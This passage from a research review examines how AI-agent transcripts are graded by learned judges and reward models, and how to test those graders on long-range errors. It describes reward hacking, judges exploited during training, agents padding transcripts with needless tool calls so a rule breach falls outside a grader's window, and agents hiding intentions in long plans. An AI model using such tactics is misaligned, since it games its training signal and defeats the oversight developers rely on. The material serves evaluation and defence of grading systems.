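Testing on the starting model's own responses did not consistently help. The correlation rose to 0.65 under PPO but fell to 0.64 under best-of-n selection. For PPO, including very good responses in the test mattered more, probably because PPO moves the policy far enough to produce them. These responses came from models before the training, so the experiment doesn't test whether responses generated during or after it would help.

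The labels were flipped at random, but a grader that loses track of early instructions repeats the same kind of mistake, and an agent can learn to exploit it. Accuracy could therefore be a worse guide for agents than these correlations suggest. The responses were also single answers, not agent transcripts.

Shum and colleagues compared graders on real agent runs. Two of the graders improved best-of-n selection by almost the same amount, 4.7% and 4.5%. When the researchers used them as rewards in reinforcement learning, one supported steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The graders' AUC, the probability that a successful run scores higher than a failed one, differed by 0.095. The one with the higher AUC was also about three times as well calibrated, so its scores matched actual success rates more closely.

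Shum and colleagues conclude that AUC and calibration both matter for training. But they compared only two graders, which differed in both, so it isn't clear which difference caused the collapse. Wen and colleagues found almost no correlation between calibration error and the quality of the resulting policy, so the case for AUC is stronger. Training against a learned grader can also succeed. The final SWE-RM model raised success on SWE-bench Verified by 3 percentage points over training with execution-based feedback such as unit tests.

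A test of the grader alone leaves out how often the agent produces the transcripts it misjudges. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured both. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with an LLM judge's verdict as the only reward, and studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept. The model almost never gave such answers by itself (19 out of 174,760), so the researchers first fine-tuned it to produce them at controlled rates. For each kind they calculated

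exposure = responses per step × share of responses of this kind × share that the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a kind of answer that makes up 4% of responses and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. One that makes up 0.3% and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns fewer than one. In the main experiment, the model exploited the judge in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure. The kind the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

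The judge's accuracy before training predicted exploitation poorly, with an AUC of 0.379, where 0.5 is chance. This comparison puts accuracy at a disadvantage because accuracy doesn't distinguish between kinds of answer for the same judge. Comparing two judges directly is more informative. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge (0.979) in all three runs and the less accurate one (0.933) in only one run.

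Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same problem, and on a hard one a wrongly accepted answer may be the only one rewarded, so its reward has more effect on training. Long agent tasks are often hard, so they may also be more vulnerable. But the experiment used one small model and short answers, and exploitation depended on deliberately planted behaviour. Exposure also predicted only the first exploit, which a different kind of answer later replaced in several runs.

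### Errors that make transcripts longer

Some grading errors reward the agent for writing longer transcripts. Wang and colleagues call one of these errors effort bias. On tasks where the tools were irrelevant, judges often marked down an agent that answered directly and preferred one that made needless tool calls. The researchers suggest that judges treat more tool use as more help, and warn that agents could exploit this by padding their transcripts.

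In the library example, 60 needless calls between steps 3 and 88 would lengthen the transcript from 74,400 to about 111,600 tokens, if they were as long as the other steps. The distance between the ban and the breach would grow from about 52,700 to 89,900 tokens. A grader with a 100,000-token window could read all of the original run but not all of the padded one. The reward for extra calls is enough to produce this padding, even if the agent isn't trying to hide the breach.

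Wang and colleagues did not train an agent against these judges, so this feedback loop is a prediction. Some related evidence comes from shorter texts. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a clinical counsellor and as a story writer, each against a reward model. Its responses grew longer and more formulaic. About 60% of the counsellor's replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward models' scores kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks fell.

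A grader that scores only the outcome can also encourage faults in the middle of a run. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that rewarding only the final state leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained, and that advanced agents may hide bad intentions in excessively long reasoning or plans.

### Retraining the grader during training

Developers can retrain the grader on newly labelled transcripts from the current agent before the agent's behaviour changes much. The reweighting bound supports this approach. If a transcript can become at most twice as likely in each round, C can reach 1,024 after ten rounds. But if the developer measures ε again on fresh transcripts before every round, the bound during that round is only twice the latest ε.

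More of the original training data may not make up for a lack of data on the agent's new behaviour. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly. Such a model fits best where it has data, so when the agent's outputs shift away from that data, the fit is wrong even with unlimited data from the original distribution.

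Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of retraining, each time collecting preferences on the latest policy's responses, training a new reward model and optimising a policy against it. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human labellers, while the policy had 410 million parameters and the smallest trained reward models 70 million. Overoptimisation, in which the policy exploits the trained reward model's mistakes, tended to shrink from round to round. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design tested. Keeping the data from all earlier rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from exploits they had already learned, so retraining the grader doesn't necessarily fix the policy.

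Continuously updating the grader can prevent a collapse in the policy's accuracy. In *Cooper* (2025), the accuracy of a policy trained against a fixed reward model fell from 58% to below 52% on a set of maths problems around step 120, while its reward jumped to almost 1.0. When the reward model changed along with the policy, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. The policy trained against the fixed reward model had reached about the same accuracy before the collapse, so the benefit was mainly stability.

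Baldo and colleagues got a less encouraging result from a single round of retraining. They expanded the counselling reward model's original data, roughly 30,000 examples, with about 15,000 pairs showing the exploits they had found. A new policy trained against the repaired model exploited it again, mostly in different ways. The reward model's test accuracy hardly changed after the retraining, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and did not reveal the old exploits, the repair or the new exploits.

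The paper's own method, which adds penalties during training, did better. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses and writes penalties for habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies these penalties to every response. Late in training, the average score on a counselling benchmark was 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without. The model that wrote the penalties also scored this benchmark, but a different judge found a similar gap, 4.05 against 3.59. Multi-turn training with up to four replies per conversation did not prevent exploitation of the reward model, and the penalties helped there too.

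This method detects habits after they have recurred across many responses. It might miss a broken instruction that takes a different form in every transcript. A repaired judge can also overfit the cases used to repair it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge tuned to 80% exact agreement with human labels on 15 cases reached only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

None of these retraining experiments used agent transcripts of ordinary length. For those transcripts, labelling is likely to be the main difficulty, because fresh transcripts help only if annotators label them correctly. If the annotators overlook the renamed argument at step 88, retraining on their labels teaches the grader to overlook it too.

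## Tests that could support a claim about long transcripts

A tester who wants to support a claim about long-range errors needs cases where the deciding passages are far apart and the right verdict is known. In the library example, the transcript has about 74,400 tokens, and the ban on interface changes comes about 1,900 tokens in, while the renamed argument comes about 54,600 tokens in. A tester can find out whether a grader connects such passages by moving, changing or removing them in several hundred different runs.

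### Report results by length and by distance

A test should report results separately by transcript length and by the distance between the passages that decide the verdict, because the verdict on a long transcript may depend only on its last page. Suppose a tester chooses lengths of 75,000 tokens (about the median agent run), 120,000 and 170,000. At each length, the tester collects cases with the deciding passages about 500, 5,000, 20,000 and 50,000 tokens apart, which makes twelve strata. The tester should measure distance from the last statement of the rule before the breach. If the agent repeats a ban in its plan at step 85 and breaks it at step 88, the grader has to look back only three steps.

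Low error rates in all twelve strata support a claim about those strata. If errors rise with the distance between passages at every transcript length, the grader probably has trouble connecting passages. If errors rise with transcript length even when the passages are 500 tokens apart, the amount of text is the more likely problem. Neither pattern is conclusive if the strata contain different kinds of task, as they did in MemoryRewardBench.

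Published tests of graders mostly report length alone. On Long-RewardBench, *To Jev or Not to Jev* found that GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% at every length, while a small judge, Kev-4B, fell from 78.0% at 4,000 tokens to 44.4% at 64,000. But the 64,000-token score comes from getting four of only nine items right, which gives a 95% interval of about 14% to 79%, and that includes Kev-4B's score at 4,000 tokens. The flip-flop experiments by Liu and colleagues are a better example of how to report distance, because the experimenters controlled how often long gaps occurred and could produce as many as they needed.

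### Plant a known defect at chosen distances

A planted-defect test starts from a correct run. In the library example, this could be a run in which the agent fixed the bug less neatly but left the interface alone. The tester replaces the edit at step 88 with the rename, then makes several copies, placing the ban at a different distance before the rename in each. Every copy contains the same breach, so differences in task difficulty can't explain a change in the grader's verdict.

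The rest of the transcript must stay consistent with the edit. Mohammadi changes one action and replays the edited list of actions in a fresh copy of the simulated support desk, so every later result comes from the environment. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a benchmark for judges of research agents, uses a language model to rewrite one step or one part of the report and leaves everything else unchanged. Two annotators then check that the fault is present, that the original lacks it and that the edit introduced no other major fault. Rewriting is easier to apply to real runs than replaying, but it could leave contradictions in a coding transcript. If a file listing at step 95 still showed the old argument name, a grader might conclude that the agent had undone the rename.

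Moving the ban closer to the breach also moves it away from the start of the transcript, where some models use information better. A tester can separate the effect of distance from the effect of position by also making copies that keep the ban at step 3 and move the breach. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) similarly varies position, with some transcripts that go wrong early and others late.

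To pass, a grader must flag the breach at every distance and leave the correct originals alone. High recall isn't enough, since one 8-billion-parameter judge in Mohammadi's study reached 99% recall by flagging 397 of 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. If a grader catches the breach at 500 tokens but misses it at 50,000, distance or position is the likely cause. If it misses the breach at every distance, it may not recognise a renamed argument as an interface change, or it may not have been asked about broken rules. On faults that left the final reply unchanged, Mohammadi's 14-billion-parameter judge had a paired discrimination of 1.00 when told to check each step, but 0.69 when it saw the same steps and was asked about the reply.

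The scoring rule also affects what a failure means. In *Time to REFLECT*, each judge scored the original and the faulty version separately, and was counted as right only if the original scored strictly higher, so a tie was an error. The best judges scored below 55% overall on each of the three groups of faults, but with ties counted as errors, this doesn't necessarily mean they were close to guessing. Qwen3-32B got 0.0% on reasoning faults, probably because it gave most pairs equal scores. A tester should count ties separately, because a grader that can't tell two versions apart differs from one that prefers the faulty version.

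### Change only the early instruction

A grader could also pass a planted-defect test by treating every renamed argument as suspicious. To rule this out, the tester adds the run's twin, in which the user permits interface changes at step 3 and the correct verdict is a pass. Adding the clumsier run under both instructions gives four versions:

| Instruction at step 3 | Agent renames the argument | Agent leaves the interface alone |
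|---|---|---|
| User forbids interface changes | Fail | Pass |
| User permits interface changes | Pass | Pass |

A grader that reacts only to the ban gives both runs in the top row a failing grade, and one that reacts only to the rename does the same to both runs in the left column. A grader has to use both passages to grade all four runs correctly.

The tester should score each set of four verdicts as a whole. A grader that passes everything gets three of the four right, or 75%, but never a complete set. For reward models, the tester should compare the two runs under the same instruction, because the training loss doesn't make scores comparable between different prompts. The clumsier run should score higher under the ban. If the rename is the better fix, the run with the rename should score higher when the user permits it.

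Success on many such sets is strong evidence that the early instruction affects the verdict in the right way. It does not show that the grader would find a rule phrased less directly, such as "our customers import this module, so be careful with it". Failure is more conclusive, because a grader that gives both twins the same verdict must be wrong about one of them.

Wang and colleagues used related edits to build some of the faulty transcripts in Plan-RewardBench. They dropped or swapped constraints, or changed a few words so that the agent followed an outdated constraint. But both transcripts in each pair respond to the same user request, so a judge could sometimes pick the better one from how it reads, without using the request.

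### Pad with irrelevant steps

In the padding test, the tester adds steps that have no bearing on the rule, such as reading documentation for an unrelated module. The verdict should stay the same. Padding between steps 3 and 88 increases both the transcript's length and the distance between them. Padding after step 88 increases the length but not that distance, and it also moves the breach further from the end. If only padding between the two steps changes the verdict, the problem is probably distance.

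The test should use both the breached run and its correct original, because the grader can misjudge them for different reasons. A breached run that starts to pass as the transcript gets longer suggests that the grader is no longer using one of the passages. A correct run that starts to fail suggests that more text causes more false alarms. A reward model's score may also rise with each added step, a length bias that an agent can learn to exploit. A grader that passes everything gives perfectly stable verdicts, so stability should count only for graders that also pass the instruction test.

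*BabelJudge* also pads transcripts. It multiplies its test results instead of averaging them, so a strong preference for longer transcripts lowers a judge's overall reliability score even if its other results are good.

The steps added in a padding test must be harmless as well as irrelevant, because a developer may reasonably mark an agent down for wasting time. In MemoryRewardBench, Tang and colleagues label the record with irrelevant information as the worse one, so a grader is supposed to prefer the other. The test therefore works best when the grader has a narrow question to answer, such as whether the agent obeyed the user's rules.

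### Give the grader only the final message

To test the labelled set, the tester gives the grader only the agent's final message and measures agreement with the labels again. If agreement barely falls, a grader can get most of the labels right without reading the rest of the transcript, so a high score on full transcripts is almost no evidence that it uses distant text. LongPPL applies the same idea to tokens by keeping only those that distant text makes easier to predict.

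If scores fall clearly when the grader sees only the final message, the labels depend on something earlier in the transcript, though it may still be recent. Testing the grader on progressively longer portions of the transcript can show how far back it is. In the library example, the last 10,000 tokens contain neither the ban nor the rename, the last 40,000 contain only the rename, and the full transcript contains both. Only cases that a grader gets right with the full transcript and wrong with the last 40,000 tokens are likely to test whether it connects the two. The comparison should use recall and false alarms, since raw agreement is a poor measure when defects are rare.

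In some labelled sets, the labels clearly depend on more than the output. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that saw only the output had a balanced accuracy of 0.565. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of good cases passed, so chance is 0.5. Adding the material used to generate the output raised recall by 0.322. Giving the judge a reference instead of that material left balanced accuracy at 0.552, so it mattered which text the judge received.

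Mohammadi's data include a set that would fail the test. A language model drove the support-desk agent through 60 conversations, and rule checks found faults in 13. A judge that read only the request and final reply flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs and 18 of the other 47. When the same judge model read and checked every step, it flagged 6 of the faulty runs and 4 of the others. Recall minus the false-alarm rate was 0.46 without the steps and 0.38 with them, so access to the steps gave no measurable advantage. In all 13 faulty runs, the agent stopped too early, which affects the reply. The conversations may be realistic, but they would be a poor basis for a claim about long-range errors.

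### Reliable labels for long cases

Human annotators often overlook long-range defects, so asking them to read full transcripts may produce wrong labels. The short-to-long method that Tang and colleagues used for their LONGRM training data avoids this by showing the judge only the relevant passages and adding the rest of the text afterwards. A tester can do the same with human judges. For the library example, annotators would read the ban, the edit at step 88 and a little surrounding text. If this comes to 1,000 tokens, they read less than 2% of the transcript. They can also debate whether renaming an argument counts as an interface change without first having to find the rename. The tester then puts the remaining steps back in their original order, because a command's result makes sense only after the command. The same label can be used at every length, so this method also supplies the cases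 for the padding test.

The label remains correct only if the restored text doesn't change the verdict. If the user lifted the ban at step 60 and the selection missed this, the annotators would fail the run, and a grader that noticed the permission and correctly passed the run would be marked wrong. The risk is greatest when a language model selects the passages, because it may miss the same distant text as the grader under test. With planted defects, the tester knows where the rule and the breach are and only has to check that nothing else in the run changes or repeats the rule. Searching for every user message and every mention of the interface would catch most such cases.

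### How many cases are enough

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3,

p ≈ 3/n

With 300 cases and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1%. For a separate 1% limit in each of the twelve strata, the tester needs 3,600 cases, 300 in each. Mohammadi gives a limit of 3.6% for 100 clean runs without a false alarm. This is slightly higher than 3/100 because it comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side.

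Requiring no misses is a harsh standard, however. A grader with a true miss rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the target, has a 74% chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss, but only a 3% chance of doing so in all twelve strata. Testers can allow a few misses if they fix the number beforehand and collect more cases:

| Misses allowed per stratum | Cases per stratum for a 1% limit | Cases for twelve strata | Chance that a grader with a 0.1% miss rate passes all twelve |
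|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,600 | 3% |
| 1 | 473 | 5,676 | 36% |
| 2 | 628 | 7,536 | 73% |
| 3 | 773 | 9,276 | 91% |

Each of the twelve limits has 95% confidence by itself, but the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 46%. To have 95% confidence in all twelve together, a tester would need about 546 cases per stratum without a miss, or 6,552 in total.

The calculation assumes independent cases, but planted defects are often variations on a few originals. One of Mohammadi's fault types adds an invented promise to the agent's reply, and the 50 faults of this type use only four different sentences. The step-checking judge caught all 8 faults that used one of these sentences, but only 1 of the 42 that used the other three. The 50 faults therefore provide much less evidence about invented promises in general than 50 separately written ones would.

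A standard approximation shows how much this matters. If each original transcript supplies m cases whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then n cases are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 300 cases from 30 transcripts and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 55, and the limit after no misses rises from 1% to 5.5%. Changing the length or distance of one transcript is useful for comparing strata, but the 300 cases within a stratum should come from 300 different runs.

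Measuring a judge's false-alarm rate requires a separate sample of clean runs. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms in the test, but the upper limit on its false-alarm rate was 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, all of its flags would be correct at a false-alarm rate of zero, but only 55% would be correct at the upper limit. Mohammadi concludes that 100 clean runs are too few to certify a judge for use as a production gate.

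### From flags to a defect rate

Once a tester has measured a grader's errors, they can correct the defect rate it reports in use. Specificity is the share of good transcripts that the grader passes. The share of transcripts it flags, called the apparent rate, consists of the defects it finds and its false alarms:

apparent rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening:

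true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose that a grader flags 1.6% of long transcripts and has a specificity of 98.97%. If its recall on these transcripts is 20%, the estimated share that should be flagged is 0.0057 / 0.1897, or 3%. If the developer wrongly assumes the 80% recall measured on short transcripts, the estimate is 0.0057 / 0.7897, or 0.7%, which is about four times too low.

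The estimated defect rate is also sensitive to specificity when defects are rare. If the developer had measured a specificity of 98.97% on 1,000 good transcripts, the 95% interval would run from about 98.3% to 99.6%. With a recall of 20%, the estimated defect rate could be anything from zero to about 6%. The developer would need many more good transcripts for a useful estimate, even if it knew the recall exactly.

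The correction fails when a grader flags nothing, as the release gate did in the ordering-agent study. With an apparent rate of zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number however many defects there are. *Catching One in Five* concludes that only independent data, such as human review, can then put a bound on the true rate. The paper also warns that recall has to refer to the same unit as the apparent rate. Recall measured on recurring patterns of faults can't properly correct a rate measured on conversations. For the same reason, recall averaged over twelve equal strata is the wrong figure for live traffic unless the defects in that traffic are spread equally across the strata.

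### Planted defects, unforeseen failures and changing graders

Mohammadi's data suggest that planted defects are sometimes easier to find than natural ones. The step-checking judge flagged 44 of the 50 runs in which the injector had made the agent stop early, but only 6 of the 13 in which the agent had stopped early on its own. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution. The injector never produced that kind of reply.

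Editing a transcript to plant a fault can also leave clues. In 75 of the planted faults, the agent refunds the wrong amount but the reply, copied from the correct run, states the right one. A judge that reads the steps can notice this mismatch, which never occurred in the real agent's 20 refund replies. A low miss rate on planted defects therefore supports a claim only about planted defects, unless there is an argument that natural ones are similar. A high miss rate is easier to interpret, because a grader that overlooks unusually easy defects will probably overlook harder ones.

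A tester can use natural defects to test the similarity, but collecting them is slow. If 3% of runs are defective, the tester has to review about 10,000 runs to find 300 defects, and only some of those will depend on distant text. A smaller sample can't establish a 1% limit, but it can reveal a large gap, as Mohammadi's 13 runs did.

Strata chosen in advance also leave out failures that nobody thought of, like the flip-flop models' errors on strings with many writes close together. In an agent transcript, the unexpected difficulty might be a rule that the user stated in another language. Testers can reduce this risk by reviewing a random sample of real transcripts and adding a stratum for each new kind of miss. The sample also gives a rough limit on how often the grader fails outside the chosen strata, but it cannot tightly limit the rate of failures too rare to appear in it.

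Finally, test results apply only to the grader and agent tested. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, its verdict stayed the same on only 289 of 400 runs. Its recall on the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. The step-checking judge gave the same verdict on 392 runs. A developer who changes the model, the prompt or that software should repeat the tests, which takes little extra work because the transcripts and labels already exist.

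Testing the grader on a new agent takes more work, because the tester has to plant defects in that agent's transcripts. If the agent is training against the grader, the reweighting bound shows how quickly an old error rate can become uninformative.

### Asking less of the grader

Developers can also make the grader's job easier by splitting the transcript and judging each part separately. *Time to REFLECT* found that judging individual steps or passages worked better than giving one verdict on the whole, particularly for structural faults that involve several stages of the research. Each part needs to come with a list of the user's instructions. In the library example, the grader must see the ban when it judges the part containing step 88. Judging part by part still misses breaches that appear only when the parts are combined. For example, an agent might stay under a spending limit in each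 of twelve parts but exceed it overall. Splitting also increases false alarms. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of good parts, and these errors are independent, it flags 11% of good transcripts split into twelve parts and 70% of those split into 120 steps.

A grader can search for the relevant passages instead of reading every part. *To Jev or Not to Jev* recommends retrieving or filtering text before giving a long input to a small judge. The search then has to connect passages that are far apart. After reading the edit at step 88, the grader might search for "argument" or "rename" and miss a rule about code that customers import.

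A judge with tools can also check the result of the agent's work directly. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested such judges on 516 transcripts from 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. For the last two, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state, which the judge could then inspect. They measured F1, which combines recall with the share of positive verdicts that are correct:

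| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | Not in the main comparison |

Tools clearly helped both models. Shi and colleagues also say that their judges with tools consistently beat the best judges without them, but Gemini 3 Pro without tools scored higher than GPT-5-mini with them. The gains varied widely. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on presentations but less than 2 on databases. Allowing more rounds of interaction improved the results, most when the limit had been very low. More reasoning effort did not reliably help.

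F1 can make a weak judge look acceptable. If half the transcripts are successes and the judge calls every one a success, its F1 is 67. Shi and colleagues aimed for a balance of successes and failures in the file and database tasks, where GPT-5-mini with tools scored 67.5 and 67.3. On those tasks, GPT-5-mini may have been little better than a judge that approved everything. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher, at 72.6 and 72.7.

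Access to the final state would help with the library example, because the renamed argument is still in the code at step 120. The judge wouldn't have to detect the edit among 120 steps, but it would still need information about the ban. It can also miss faults that leave no trace in the final state, such as when an agent deletes a protected file and restores it, or issues a correct refund without the required eligibility check.

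A program can sometimes do the check without a grader. To check whether the agent obeyed the ban, it would list the library's public functions and their arguments before and after the run and report any differences. The distance between steps 3 and 88 doesn't affect this comparison. But a person or a model must first turn the user's sentence into a check, and must update it if the user later allows an exception. The comparison would also miss a rename that the agent released to users and then reversed before the run ended.

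Rules can be too narrow or too strict. Mohammadi's eight rules caught every fault of four types but none of the other two. An additional rule requiring a fixed order of tool calls caught all 50 faults of one of the missed types without flagging any clean scripted runs. But it flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that had passed the original rules, because a real agent doesn't always follow the script.

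Small specialised models are a middle option between programs and general judges. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a model that only checks whether one text follows from another found 92.7% of errors when each claim came with its evidence. A language-model judge with the source found about as many but raised more false alarms; the small model raised a quarter fewer. On summaries, which paraphrase their sources, the small model's balanced accuracy was 0.522, barely above chance. It would probably have similar trouble recognising a breach when the rule and the agent's action are worded differently.

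Developers can combine these methods, for example by having one model extract the user's rules, a program check those it can, and a judge with tools check the rest. The tests then need to cover the whole system, because any stage can miss a breach. If the first model extracts 95% of the rules and the later checks catch 95% of the breaches of extracted rules, the system catches about 90% of all breaches, even if both stages pass their own tests.
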